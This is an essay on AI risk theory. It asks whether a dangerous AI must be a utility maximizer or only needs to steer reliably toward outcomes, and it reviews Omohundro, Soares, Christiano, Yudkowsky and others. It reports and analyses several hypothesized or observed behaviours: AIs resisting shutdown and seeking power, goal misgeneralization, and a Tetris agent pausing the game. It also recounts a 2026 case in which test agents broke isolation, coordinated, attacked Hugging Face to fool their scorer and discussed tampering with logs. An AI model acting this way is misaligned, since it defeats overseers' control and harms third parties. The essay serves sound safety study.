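# Whether dangerous AI must be a maximizer or need only steer reliably toward outcomes

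## What is being asked: maximizing, steering and following heuristics

Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often model it as an agent with a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent estimates what each available action would lead to and takes the one with the highest expected score. These researchers conclude that such an agent has reason to gather resources, stay in operation and keep people from altering its goals. Critics reply that the model does not fit the neural networks developers actually build, which may be large collections of learned responses with no utility function.

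Critics who object that AI systems have no utility function have a strong case if only a maximizer would seek power and resist correction. But the same argument for danger might apply to any system that reliably brings about certain outcomes despite obstacles. In that case, lacking a utility function would not be a reason to think a system is safe.

### The classic argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument an early and much-discussed form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which describes "drives", meaning tendencies that advanced AI systems will show unless their designers explicitly counteract them. When he presented the paper at a conference in March 2008 (transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), his example was a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so shutdown scores very low by its own values and it acts to prevent it. The same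 reasoning favours breaking into other machines to make copies of itself, and taking whatever space, energy and matter would help its play. Omohundro said he did not care what the goal was, or whether the system consisted of neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The superintelligent will* (2012), put the argument in general terms with two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so nobody can count on a very capable system having benign aims. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, typically survival and resources, because these are useful for many ends. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, later used decision theory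 to test the second thesis on an imagined agent with randomly selected desires. He found that instrumental rationality biases the agent towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its present desires.

Omohundro's argument has a short version and a long one, which make different assumptions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced it to the claim that an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. This version assumes only that the agent has a goal, that being off prevents it from pursuing that goal, and that it can connect these two facts, so it doesn't require a utility function.

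The long version of the argument, in the 2008 talk, does rely on utility. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without improving its position by its own standards. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such flaws, including flaws no rival has yet exploited. Omohundro concluded that the limit of this process is a rational economic agent, with an explicit utility function that it guards against change. Most of the criticism below concerns this version.

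### The objection from heuristics

Developers train a neural network by running it on many examples or tasks and repeatedly making small changes to its parameters that improve its score. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does next. Training favours policies that score well, but it does not determine how they work internally. A heuristic policy, which consists of learned responses to situations and makes no general comparison of outcomes, can also score well.

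In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah illustrates the difference with two tic-tac-toe players. One runs the minimax algorithm on the rules and the current board, working through the possible continuations to pick the move with the best result against a perfect opponent. The other looks up the position in a table and plays the move listed there. The two play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The minimax player still plays perfectly, but the table player keeps making the same moves as before and loses to almost anyone.

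For Shah, calling an agent goal-directed is a prediction about how it will behave in new situations of this sort. Shutdown may well be one, and Omohundro's forecast is about what a system will do when a person tries to switch it off. We can predict this well from the system's goal if it resembles the minimax player, but if it resembles the table, its behavior will depend on its learned responses, and we can infer very little from the goal its designers had in mind. The comparison somewhat overstates what a table can do, since tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions and nobody could write out such a table for running a company.

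In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah points out that a programmer can write algorithms that select actions without searching over them and rating their consequences, even when the resulting system is intelligent. He still thinks it quite likely that a superintelligent system would be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient, but he denies that any principle of rationality makes this inevitable.

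### Three claims in one word

The claim that an AI "is a maximizer" may mean any of three things. The strongest is that the system is an explicit maximizer, which scores its options by their expected outcomes and picks the one with the highest score. In principle, one could check this by examining the system's workings. A much weaker claim is that the system is representable as a maximizer, meaning that its behaviour is the best possible under some utility function. The third is that the system shows outcome-steering, this report's term for behaviour that brings about the same kind of outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles, whatever happens inside the system.

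The way an agent chooses actions does not by itself show whether it steers toward particular outcomes. Shah mentions an agent that searches through its possible actions and selects those beginning with the letter "A". This agent scores its actions but doesn't steer the world anywhere in particular. Many humans do pursue goals with some success, yet he points out that their brains have no built-in goal that they use to choose actions.

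Representability differs from the other properties because every system has it. For any policy, we can define a utility function U over complete histories of what the system observed and did. U = 1 if every action in the history is the one the policy prescribes given the observations up to that point, and U = 0 otherwise. A system that follows the policy gets U = 1 with certainty, and no alternative can score higher. The policy therefore maximizes expected utility, whatever its other properties.

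Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that knowing a system maximizes some utility function doesn't tell us whether it will protect itself. For example, a robot whose motors are driven by a random number generator does nothing but twitch. If we count the random numbers among its observations, the construction applies, and the robot perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly this twitching. When its battery runs down, it doesn't try to recharge, and it loses no utility because its policy never called for recharging. A robot trying to twitch as many times as possible over the next century also maximizes a utility function, but it would have reason to guard its battery and perhaps to secure spares.

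*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts the point and extends it to every object in the universe, since each one perfectly maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour. But it adds that if something is worth modelling as an expected-utility maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is modelling it. The twitching robot is not worth modelling this way, because anyone writing down its utility function must already know every twitch. The model works well for a good chess player because "it prefers winning" is a short description that predicts moves in positions nobody has seen before.

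### What the coherence theorems leave out

Omohundro's claim that self-improving systems will end up as utility maximizers is an example of what people in AI safety call coherence arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, defends these arguments as excellent reasons for using expected utility by default when thinking about advanced AI. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the usual reasoning in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Theorems supposedly establish that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Since advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies, the reasoning goes, it will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

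Thornley went through the theorems that people cite and reported that none of them establishes the first premise. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences between lotteries, that is, gambles over outcomes. An agent is representable as an expected-utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
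- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when the same chance of a third lottery dilutes both.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem contains nothing about losses or exploitation. Connecting its axioms to losses requires separate arguments, known as money pumps, which rely on additional assumptions.

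Thornley's main target is completeness. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. An indifferent agent would let the dollar decide. This agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness. It looks exploitable: it might give up the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, ending a dollar down. But it can protect itself with a simple rule, never to choose an option that it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. On some modest assumptions about foresight, the rule defeats every money pump for completeness and never makes the agent act against its preferences. The agent wastes nothing, and yet no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars represents it. (The trivial construction for the twitching robot still applies,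 but only because it scores entire histories of action and not the goods the agent ends up with.)

One commenter on the post objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and proved a small theorem that, on certain assumptions, an agent that nobody can money-pump has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that having no circular preferences is much weaker than having a utility function. The two agreed about most of the substance, including the commenter's view that a case for AI risk needs a separate argument for why the AI would be goal-directed. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up by someone else, tried to make the disputed claim precise and proved it false in general.

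The premise that capable systems avoid dominated strategies is also doubtful. A committee of three can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X by majority vote, even if each member's ranking is consistent. Successful organizations still decide by vote, presumably because few people can exploit the cycle and voting has other advantages. An AI developer whose effort is limited might reasonably leave similar flaws unfixed.

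Shah's objection is more basic than a dispute over any single axiom. Coherence arguments describe how an agent that already has preferences should serve them, but they can't establish that a system has preferences about the state of the world. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defends the more modest position that the arguments describe a pressure towards goal-directedness. That may well be right, but the strength of the pressure depends on how people build and select AI systems, which no theorem about preferences can determine.

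### Steering without a maximizer

The remaining question is whether the danger comes from explicit maximizing or from steering, and answering it requires a definition of steering that does not fit every system. Alex Flint offers one in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any state in a large set (the basin of attraction) into a much smaller set (the target configurations), even when disturbed along the way.

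One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It holds an estimate x, starting at 1, and repeatedly moves x a small step downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which has a minimum at √2. If someone overwrites x with 3 while the program is running, the next steps carry it back towards √2. Most software would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change. Flint counts every number the computer can store as part of the basin of attraction, the set of values from which the program reaches √2. That is too broad, because if someone overwrites x with −1, the program settles on −√2, the function's other minimum.

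Many systems fail Flint's test. If someone moves one of the balls rolling on a billiard table, they all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite that is pushed stays in its new orbit, and the twitching robot, if carried across the room, twitches there instead. The test also answers a worry that *Defining optimization* raises, that one could declare whatever happened to be the target all along, because Flint requires the system to reach the target from many different starting points.

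A ball rolling into a valley meets Flint's definition, which may therefore seem too broad. The ball reaches the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and recovers from a shove, but a low fence across the slope stops it. Flint then adds a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, and the robot can lift the ball over the fence. He places both cases on a continuous scale, from systems that withstand a few kinds of disturbance to systems that withstand a great many. He applies the definition to the ball, valley and robot together, and does not assume that every such system contains a separable part that does the optimizing. To apply the definition to an AI, one can ask how adding the AI changes which outcomes its surroundings tend towards and what interference that tendency can withstand.

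A thermostat is a slightly stronger example of steering than the ball. It brings a room to within a degree or so of its setting from a wide range of starting temperatures, and if someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. It doesn't predict anything, compare options or protect its setting. If someone turns the dial from 20 degrees to 16, it will hold the room at 16 just as reliably. This is a simple case of what Flint calls retargetability, where a small change to a system redirects it to a different outcome.

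A strong chess program steers within a narrower world but against much cleverer opposition. It can reach the small set of positions in which it has won from an enormous number of others, even though its opponent tries to stop it with every move. If someone removes one of its pawns mid-game, it still plays to win. If it works by searching ahead and scoring positions, it is also close to an explicit maximizer. Yet anyone can switch it off, because its predictions and options cover only the board. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, can predict what happens when somebody switches it off, and it has actions available that would prevent this. Both machines compare outcomes and pick the best, so explicit maximizing is not enough to produce the behaviour Omohundro feared.

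It is harder to say whether a dangerous AI must be a maximizer, and the answer may differ for two kinds of conduct. One is power-seeking, which means moving towards states from which a system could achieve a wide range of goals. The other is resistance to correction, which means acting to prevent or evade shutdown, retraining or redirection. The question for each is whether steering towards outcomes is enough to produce it. A thermostat steers but does neither, so the question concerns systems much further up Flint's scale, which keep reaching their outcomes across many situations and despite many kinds of obstacle, perhaps including people who try to stop them.

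## The argument that hard tasks require steering, and the reply that steering can be borrowed

A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees because few things interfere with it. Much more can go wrong when building a new kind of power station. Suppliers go bankrupt, the ground turns out to be wet, and a regulator changes the rules halfway through. One influential argument is that people will want AI to do jobs like this, and that only a system far up Flint's scale can do them. The argument doesn't involve utility functions, so the objection that neural networks are not maximizers doesn't directly refute it.

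### Soares's argument from long tasks

The best-known statement of this argument is *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT, had become quite capable without appearing to want anything, and some people taunted those who had predicted "agents" by asking when they would admit their mistake. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as a novel engineering project or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. He thought this weakness and their apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact.

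Soares's reasoning starts from the surprises that interrupt any long task in the real world. Nobody can write a plan in advance that deals with them all. In an earlier comment, he gave the example of a researcher doing biological experiments. A plan that replaced the researcher would have to include a response to each possible result of the first experiment, then to each possible result of the next, and so on. With ten possible results per experiment, a plan for twelve experiments in a row would need a trillion branches. Something therefore has to work out the responses as the surprises arrive. Those responses must also serve the same target, since a system that took up a new target after every setback would not reach its original one. So success requires something that keeps noticing obstacles, finding ways past them and returning to its target.

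Soares calls this "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, which means the same as outcome-steering. He makes no claim about feelings or internal machinery. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky: nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might well start talking about its goals without knowing how it worked.

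Wanting of this kind comes in degrees, and Soares grants that a chess program has some of it. He expects a system to steer more consistently the more its success depends on making and revising long plans. His title mentions only a correlation, but he makes a stronger claim in the text, where he writes that imagining an AI that succeeds at long tasks without more wanting is imagining "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

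The argument so far would also apply to a perfectly loyal assistant. To explain why such an AI could be dangerous, Soares adds that its target need not be the one its developers intended, though he admits that he argues for this claim even less. He compares AI training with human evolution. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them. Pursuing these usually led to descendants, so an alien watching might have concluded that humans were trying to have as many descendants as possible. The invention of birth control showed that they weren't. If an AI has similarly picked up a mix of targets that merely correlated with good performance in training, its developers may one day notice and try to shut it down. By then the AI would excel at getting past obstacles, including their attempt to stop it.

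The last step does not follow from skill at long tasks alone. A good builder works around a bankrupt supplier or a flooded site but stops when the client cancels the building, because the client's consent was part of the builder's target. The overseer in Soares's argument becomes an obstacle only if the system's target leaves out the overseer's wishes, and Soares expects that because of the claim about mismatched targets, not the claim about long tasks.

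Developers might try to avoid the problem by building AI that takes no initiative. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that passivity conflicts with usefulness and that laziness would be hard to make robust. When AI systems have acted a bit lazy, the companies have retrained them to push harder, and work such as developing medical cures will require still more initiative. This argument about what customers will pay for resembles Shah's point about economic efficiency. Customer demand gives developers a motive to build steering systems even if Soares is wrong that hard tasks require them.

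### Yudkowsky and Ngo on dangerous plans

In September 2021, two years before Soares's post, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky had discussed similar questions in a long written conversation. Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, thought people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do while being much less agentic. He felt safer about systems that solve intellectual problems than about systems that achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every AI output has effects in the world, and that if a powerful mind's outputs can start dangerous events, describing its work as "intellectual problems" in a code comment makes no difference.

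Yudkowsky expected that soon after the first developers could build world-destroying AI, many others would be able to as well, so somebody would have to use an early system to do something drastic enough to prevent that. As Shah summarized the argument in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2022), the AI must at that point be producing high-impact plans, and such plans are "consequentialist". The word here describes plans made by looking at where each step leads, not a moral theory.

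This argument places the danger in the plan, whoever produces it. A plan that would succeed at something enormous has to include ways around whatever might stop it, including people. A system with no wants could print such a plan, and anyone who carried it out without understanding every step would bring about the same result as an AI acting alone. The argument assumes a search that checks whether plans work but not what else they do, and the system running that search need not be a maximizer or care what happens after it answers.

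Ngo hoped that developers could get the useful abilities without the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky replied that a system trained to drive red cars very well would also learn something about driving blue ones, because training would find patterns that work for both. He thought that designing machines, doing science and taking over the world also have a lot in common, because each is a search for an action whose result gets a high score. Training an AI to do one of them well could therefore leave it close to being able to do the others, even if it had never tried them.

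Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics. He thought someone could plausibly build a non-agentic superhuman theorem prover, and said that if a machine-readable proof could somehow save the world, he would drop everything else to work on that. A computer can check a proof, and a theorem need not describe anything on Earth. He thought science was harder to separate from agency, because a scientist makes hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment means searching for a set-up with particular consequences.

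Ngo thought these were differences of degree. An AI that looks for patterns in particle collider data needs much less skill at influencing the world than a chief executive does. An AI might also never develop abilities that don't help it during training, such as long-term memory. He imagined an AI that does excellent experimental work for a few hours or days but forgets what it is doing if left running for a month. He also doubted that human ambition reveals much about intelligence in general, since our ancestors had to survive and compete within a tribe, and question-answering systems have no such history. Yudkowsky agreed that this history matters but denied that it is the whole explanation.

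Ngo seems to me to have the stronger argument about what is possible, since Yudkowsky himself said that his model of intelligence rules out very little. I am less optimistic about what developers will choose. An AI that loses track of its task after a few days is safer than one that doesn't, but it is also less valuable, and by July 2026 OpenAI was running agents that worked on a shared project for days.

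### A text predictor that writes an agent

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) tells a story about how a system without wants could produce a dangerous plan. The developer in the story has taken every obvious precaution. The machine is a very good text predictor that keeps no memory between uses, can manage the equivalent of about ten seconds of coherent human thought at a time, and has no aim of getting better at its job. It doesn't know what day it is or who is using it.

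The user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends two online shops. The user asks for a better way, and the model returns a few lines of code that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for a program to carry out each idea, and run the programs. The model predicted what a helpful and clever assistant would write, which requires no hidden motive. Such an assistant would know that language models can turn simple ideas into working code.

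The story ends with the user reading the code and deciding not to run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened otherwise. The code might have crashed, or placed a dozen annoying orders. Or one of the calls to the model might have identified a lack of coordination and written a program to supply it. That program might have led to others, until a growing population of programs was improving itself in pursuit of paperclips. No part of the original model had this goal. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from "optimality", meaning extreme skill at general tasks, and that agents are just the most effective tool available. Telling the model not to call itself wouldn't help much, because it could recommend calling a different model.

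In a comment on the essay, Shah complained that it started from a high-level intuition, built elaborate explanations around it and then presented them as an argument. He objected, for example, to the claim that agency is orthogonal to optimization power, which he considered clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms. He thought the claim seemed right only at a level of abstraction too high to be useful.

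The criticism is fair for the later part of the story. Veedrac admits that nothing in training selected the model for answers so much better than those it was trained on, and calls it "pure coincidence" that a self-improving agent is a very good answer to a question about paperclips. That leaves little reason to expect a text predictor to give that answer when it could give a merely plausible one. The model also just waits for the next question after the user refuses, whereas a system that steered towards paperclips would have had reason to persuade the user. But the early part of the story has proved realistic. Programmers were soon deliberately connecting language models to loops much like the one in the essay, with tools such as AutoGPT.

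### Christiano's replies

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares in the discussion below the post, with an objection about what those loops contain. Suppose a system is good at answering the question "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" It may or may not want X. To find out, we can ask it the same question about Y. If it answers equally well, it has a general skill at working out which actions lead to which consequences, and the target came from the question. The system then works out how to reach a goal, but its steering is borrowed from the person who writes the prompt, who chooses the goal and can change it by writing another prompt.

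The trillion branches rule out a complete plan written in advance, but they don't refute this. As another commenter pointed out, the user can ask again whenever something unexpected happens. Each answer takes account of the latest obstacle. Soares's argument shows that something must keep computing new responses, but a question-answering model can do that without keeping a target of its own from one question to the next.

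Christiano also accused Soares of moving between two senses of "want". Everybody agrees that a language model asked how to achieve X will suggest methods, and will suggest others when the first ones fail. If that is wanting, then a system that completes a long task wants to complete it by definition. But the argument for danger depends on people being unable to control or test for what the AI wants. As Christiano saw it, the argument had two premises: an AI system that achieves a long task wanted to achieve it, and an AI that wants something will undermine its overseers' tests and safety measures. The first is true in the weak sense of "want" and the second is plausible in a stronger one, so he called combining them "a sleight of hand".

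Christiano also thought the evidence counted against Soares. If AI could neither want things nor do long tasks, its lack of wants would not be evidence either way. But AI systems were managing longer and longer tasks without showing wants of the worrying kind, so he thought people who had expected agents should change their minds at least somewhat. He asked for an example of a task that AI could not do before it became "want-y", and suspected that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research ten times faster. He thought foreshadowing was a poor example, because an author can decide what will happen, make a note of it, and write the earlier chapters with the note at hand.

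Another commenter proposed settling the matter with predictions. They were 85 per cent confident that if AIs could write competitive novels by December 2025, they could do so while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Someone replied that nobody knew how to measure whether a system is tool-like, and that most of the disagreement was about that.

Christiano still thought that a system which gets high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that regularly went along with reward in training, and that this tendency grows with competence. Soares thinks long, difficult tasks push a system toward having wants, whereas Christiano attributes this to how people train it, so their predictions differ. On Christiano's account, a system could carry out a year-long project without any worrying wants if a person or a simple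 program kept prompting it, while a system trained hard for reward on much shorter tasks could have them.

### How far ahead the wanting reaches

Another commenter in the same discussion gives a related reply about time. Suppose people want an AI to pursue an objective over six months. They could train it on the final result, or have a person review one hour of its work at a time and rate how promising the actions seem. An AI trained the second way is more likely to want the reviewer to approve of the last hour than to want the six-month result. It could still serve the longer goal, just as an employee who thinks only about this week can serve a company whose managers think about next year.

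Somebody objected that companies are full of people who want things, since employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses. The commenter agreed but said that these wants need not be long-term, and that how far ahead they reach matters a lot for danger. An AI that cares only about its next rating has little to gain from a scheme that would take a year to succeed. Rating short stretches of work may have a drawback, because a reviewer who sees only an hour's work will sometimes reward the wrong thing. But training on final results is slow and expensive if each result takes six months.

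Short-lived goals can still be dangerous. Another commenter compared many human goals to a business that makes apple pies. It forms when pies are profitable and dissolves when they aren't, without trying to last forever. AI goals might come and go in the same way, unlike those of Omohundro's agent, which guards its utility function against change. But while pies are profitable, the business gets around most obstacles, and the commenter expected an AI with a temporary goal to do the same while the goal was active.

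### The chess program and the system around the model

One commenter also objected to Soares's chess example. If you turn over the board in the middle of a game, swap some pieces or refuse to make the program's moves for it, the program does nothing to stop you, because it has no representation of the physical board. The commenter argued that either the program counts as wanting to win, and we can't infer from wanting how an AI will behave in the real world, or it doesn't, and an AI can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

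One participant in the thread replied that the program does want to win, but only within the space its inputs and outputs give it. Nothing in its training could have taught it about tables and hands. If a general model that had learned from everything people have written, and could send any text, were trained with extreme pressure never to lose at chess, it would have many more ways to avoid losing, and some of them would involve acting on the world outside the game. Another participant pointed out that the easiest way is never to play. A program that learned to play Tetris had already done something similar by pausing the game to avoid losing.

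I think this answers the objection but weakens Soares's argument. Success at long tasks in a closed domain such as chess is not evidence of the steering that would worry an overseer. That kind of steering requires a domain that includes the overseer, as with Omohundro's chess robot, and a system that can predict and influence what the overseer does. Soares's engineering examples meet the first condition. Whether an AI doing engineering would have to meet the second depends on how much of the work people do themselves.

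Defenders of Soares also argued that we should look for wanting in the whole system, not only in the language model. A model on its own may have no lasting target, but developers usually run it inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out its suggestions and reports back what happened. Together, the model and scaffold form a system that holds on to a target and keeps finding ways around obstacles.

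*Steering systems* works out an example with four parts:

- a set of actions the system can take, such as everything one can do with a web browser;
- a world model, which predicts the situation that an action would lead to;
- an evaluator, which gives each predicted situation a score;
- a planner, which picks out the few actions worth exploring.

A short piece of code connects them. It has the planner pick some actions, carries them out or predicts their results, scores each new situation, and repeats from there until it finds a situation with a high enough score. Each part could be harmless alone, and a person could even do the planner's or the evaluator's job. Yet the whole system might become far better at steering as soon as somebody installs a more accurate world model or lets it run longer, even if none of the parts has developed a goal. According to the essay, training GPT-4 took hundreds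 of engineers, but a single developer can write the code that turns such a model into an agent.

This refutes the idea that a system must be safe because its language model has no goals, but it doesn't refute Christiano's reply, because the target may still be a line in the prompt that anyone can read and change. In the discussion of Soares's post, the commenter who had raised the time horizon argued that the agents of 2023 were like this. Their long-term aim didn't come from the model, which was the part nobody understood. People had designed the scaffolds and understood how they worked, and they could read the intermediate goals in the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

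One of Soares's defenders agreed that such a system would be very safe, but said it would still count as wanting things. On this reading, Soares had claimed only that systems able to do long tasks tend to want things, and whether people could see and control those wants was a separate question. This preserves the claim in the title but gives up much of what made it alarming, because an overseer who can read and replace a system's target is not just another obstacle to that system.

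The two sides largely agreed that enough reinforcement learning would change the situation. It rewards a model for completing tasks, so most of an agent's persistence could come from the model's training instead of the scaffold, and the target would no longer be a line in a prompt. Another participant expected this to happen because agents that pursue goals more forcefully would bring their owners money and power, which few people would turn down.

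### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit flaws in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026) describes what happened, based on an investigation for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Most of the agents involved in the incident were copies of an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 1,200 did so. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly believed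 that the automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. They seem to have attacked chiefly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents recognized that this was outside their assignment, but over 90 per cent of those already active on the message board joined in anyway. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

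The incident shows agents both steering past limits and narrowly pursuing scores. As Soares predicted, the agents kept returning to a target their developers had not intended, and treated their isolation and another company's security as obstacles. But the target was a passing mark, which is closer to Christiano's forecast that systems trained for reward will seek reward or something correlated with it. When agents discussed tampering with the records of their own actions, the reasoning Wijk and colleagues saw was always about deceiving the scorer, never people. Some agents also risked failing their own task to get information for the others. The investigators could not question the main model, relied heavily on unreliable AI tools to read the transcripts, and did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, so nobody can yet say whether a different prompt would have prevented it.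 METR (2026) had already found in its June progress report that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or appear to, but it knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

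## Whether a system that steers reliably must contain a planner

Soares argued that something in a system has to work out responses to surprises as they arrive. The natural candidate is a planner, a part of the system that predicts the results of alternative actions and selects among them. If reliable steering always came from a planner, the distinction between "maximizer" and "steerer" would matter less. A planner that always selects the result with the highest score is an explicit maximizer, and many other planners would resemble one closely enough for the classic argument to apply in some form. Developers could also search a network for its planner and try to find out what the planner was aiming at.

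### A table for every surprise

A system can steer reliably in a small world without a planner, as Shah's tic-tac-toe table shows. Suppose a courier robot has to take a parcel across town, and 20 things could go wrong on the way, such as a shut bridge or a broken lift. If these surprises are independent, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576. A table that lists the right route for each combination will get the parcel through whenever a route exists, and it would fit on a phone. But every further surprise doubles the table's length, so 40 surprises need about 1.1 trillion rows, and 300 need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. The robot would also need a separate table for each destination.

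Something also has to fill in the rows. If a programmer works out the best route for each combination, the planning still happens, but before the robot sets off. Training could fill in rows by trial and error, but only for combinations that came up.

The number of rules doubles with each added surprise only if every combination needs its own response, and often it doesn't. If each surprise has the same response whatever else happens, as when a broken lift always means taking the stairs, 20 rules are enough. If the right response depends on pairs of surprises, there are 190 pairs with four combinations each, which makes 760 rules. A heuristic policy built from such rules can handle combinations that nobody listed. It is likely to fail when the right response depends on many surprises at once, as when a long detour makes sense only because both bridges are shut and the ferry has stopped. The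 doubling therefore rules out giant tables, but it rules out heuristics only where many obstacles interact.

### Barnett's lunar lander

Matthew Barnett (2020), in *Malign generalization without internal search*, argued that learned responses are enough to cause harm. He was replying to a worry about "mesa-optimizers", which he thought was too narrow. Mesa-optimizers are networks that learn during training to search for actions that serve an internal objective, which may differ from the one their developers intended.

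His example is an agent that controls a lunar lander by repeatedly checking which of several situations it is in and running the response attached to that situation. A landing pad is a patch of ground between two flags, but every pad in training is also red, so the agent learns to look for red. If red ground lies to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45 per cent and the right at 50, and if red lies to the right, it does the reverse. When red is directly below, it runs both at 35. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the agent steers competently into the crater, although no part of it compares outcomes. More knowledge of the world wouldn't correct this, since the agent located the red ground accurately.

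Barnett expected readers to object that only simple agents work this way. He replied that the responses could be elaborate subroutines, such as proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris, and that some could search. Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the 2019 paper that set out the worry about mesa-optimizers, answered that this was just optimization with an objective that depends on the situation. He still thought that capabilities robust enough to be dangerous would need optimization, though he was unsure. Barnett asked him to imagine a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Any objective written down for this person only restates the instructions. Another commenter thought that a huge lookup table could replace search in principle but would probably lose to agents that search. Humans evolved to search over actions, which suggests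 that bundles of heuristics weren't good enough.

Barnett is right that the fault can lie in the outer loop, so an inspector who looks only for a search with a bad objective could miss it. But the capable version of his agent calls planners as subroutines. His argument shows that an agent can competently pursue the wrong thing without a planner, but it doesn't show how competent such an agent can become.

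### Keys and chests

Barnett had also suggested a test, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues carried out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent in a new environment keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. Their agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up a key by touching it, uses up one key to open each chest, and gets reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

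In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen. The researchers report lower reward than in training but don't say how often this behaviour occurred. Training had given the agent little reason to act differently. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar maze, explains that an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that values only chests when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but makes long detours when there are 10 keys and 3 chests.

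The key-collecting agent steers, since it finds its way to keys through mazes it has never seen. It is less certain that it does so without a planner. Its network had no memory between steps, so it couldn't carry a plan forward, but it might have made a new short plan at each step. Langosco and colleagues did not look for a planner. They state that goal misgeneralization can occur without learned search, and that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address such search.

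A second game in the same study gives more direct evidence against an explicit maximizer. The training method used a "critic", an output that estimates future reward and helps train the policy. In the training levels, a coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end. The critic learned to give its highest estimates just before the wall, while the policy learned to run right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so its behaviour did not maximize the critic's estimates.

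### The world-model theorem

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training will tend to avoid search altogether, because search takes computation and memory that a network of fixed size could use for a better policy. It allows that training may still select for control or other features of goal-directed behaviour. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen takes the opposite view, that a system can get past new obstacles only if it has some model of why actions lead to outcomes and chooses its actions because of the outcomes it is after.

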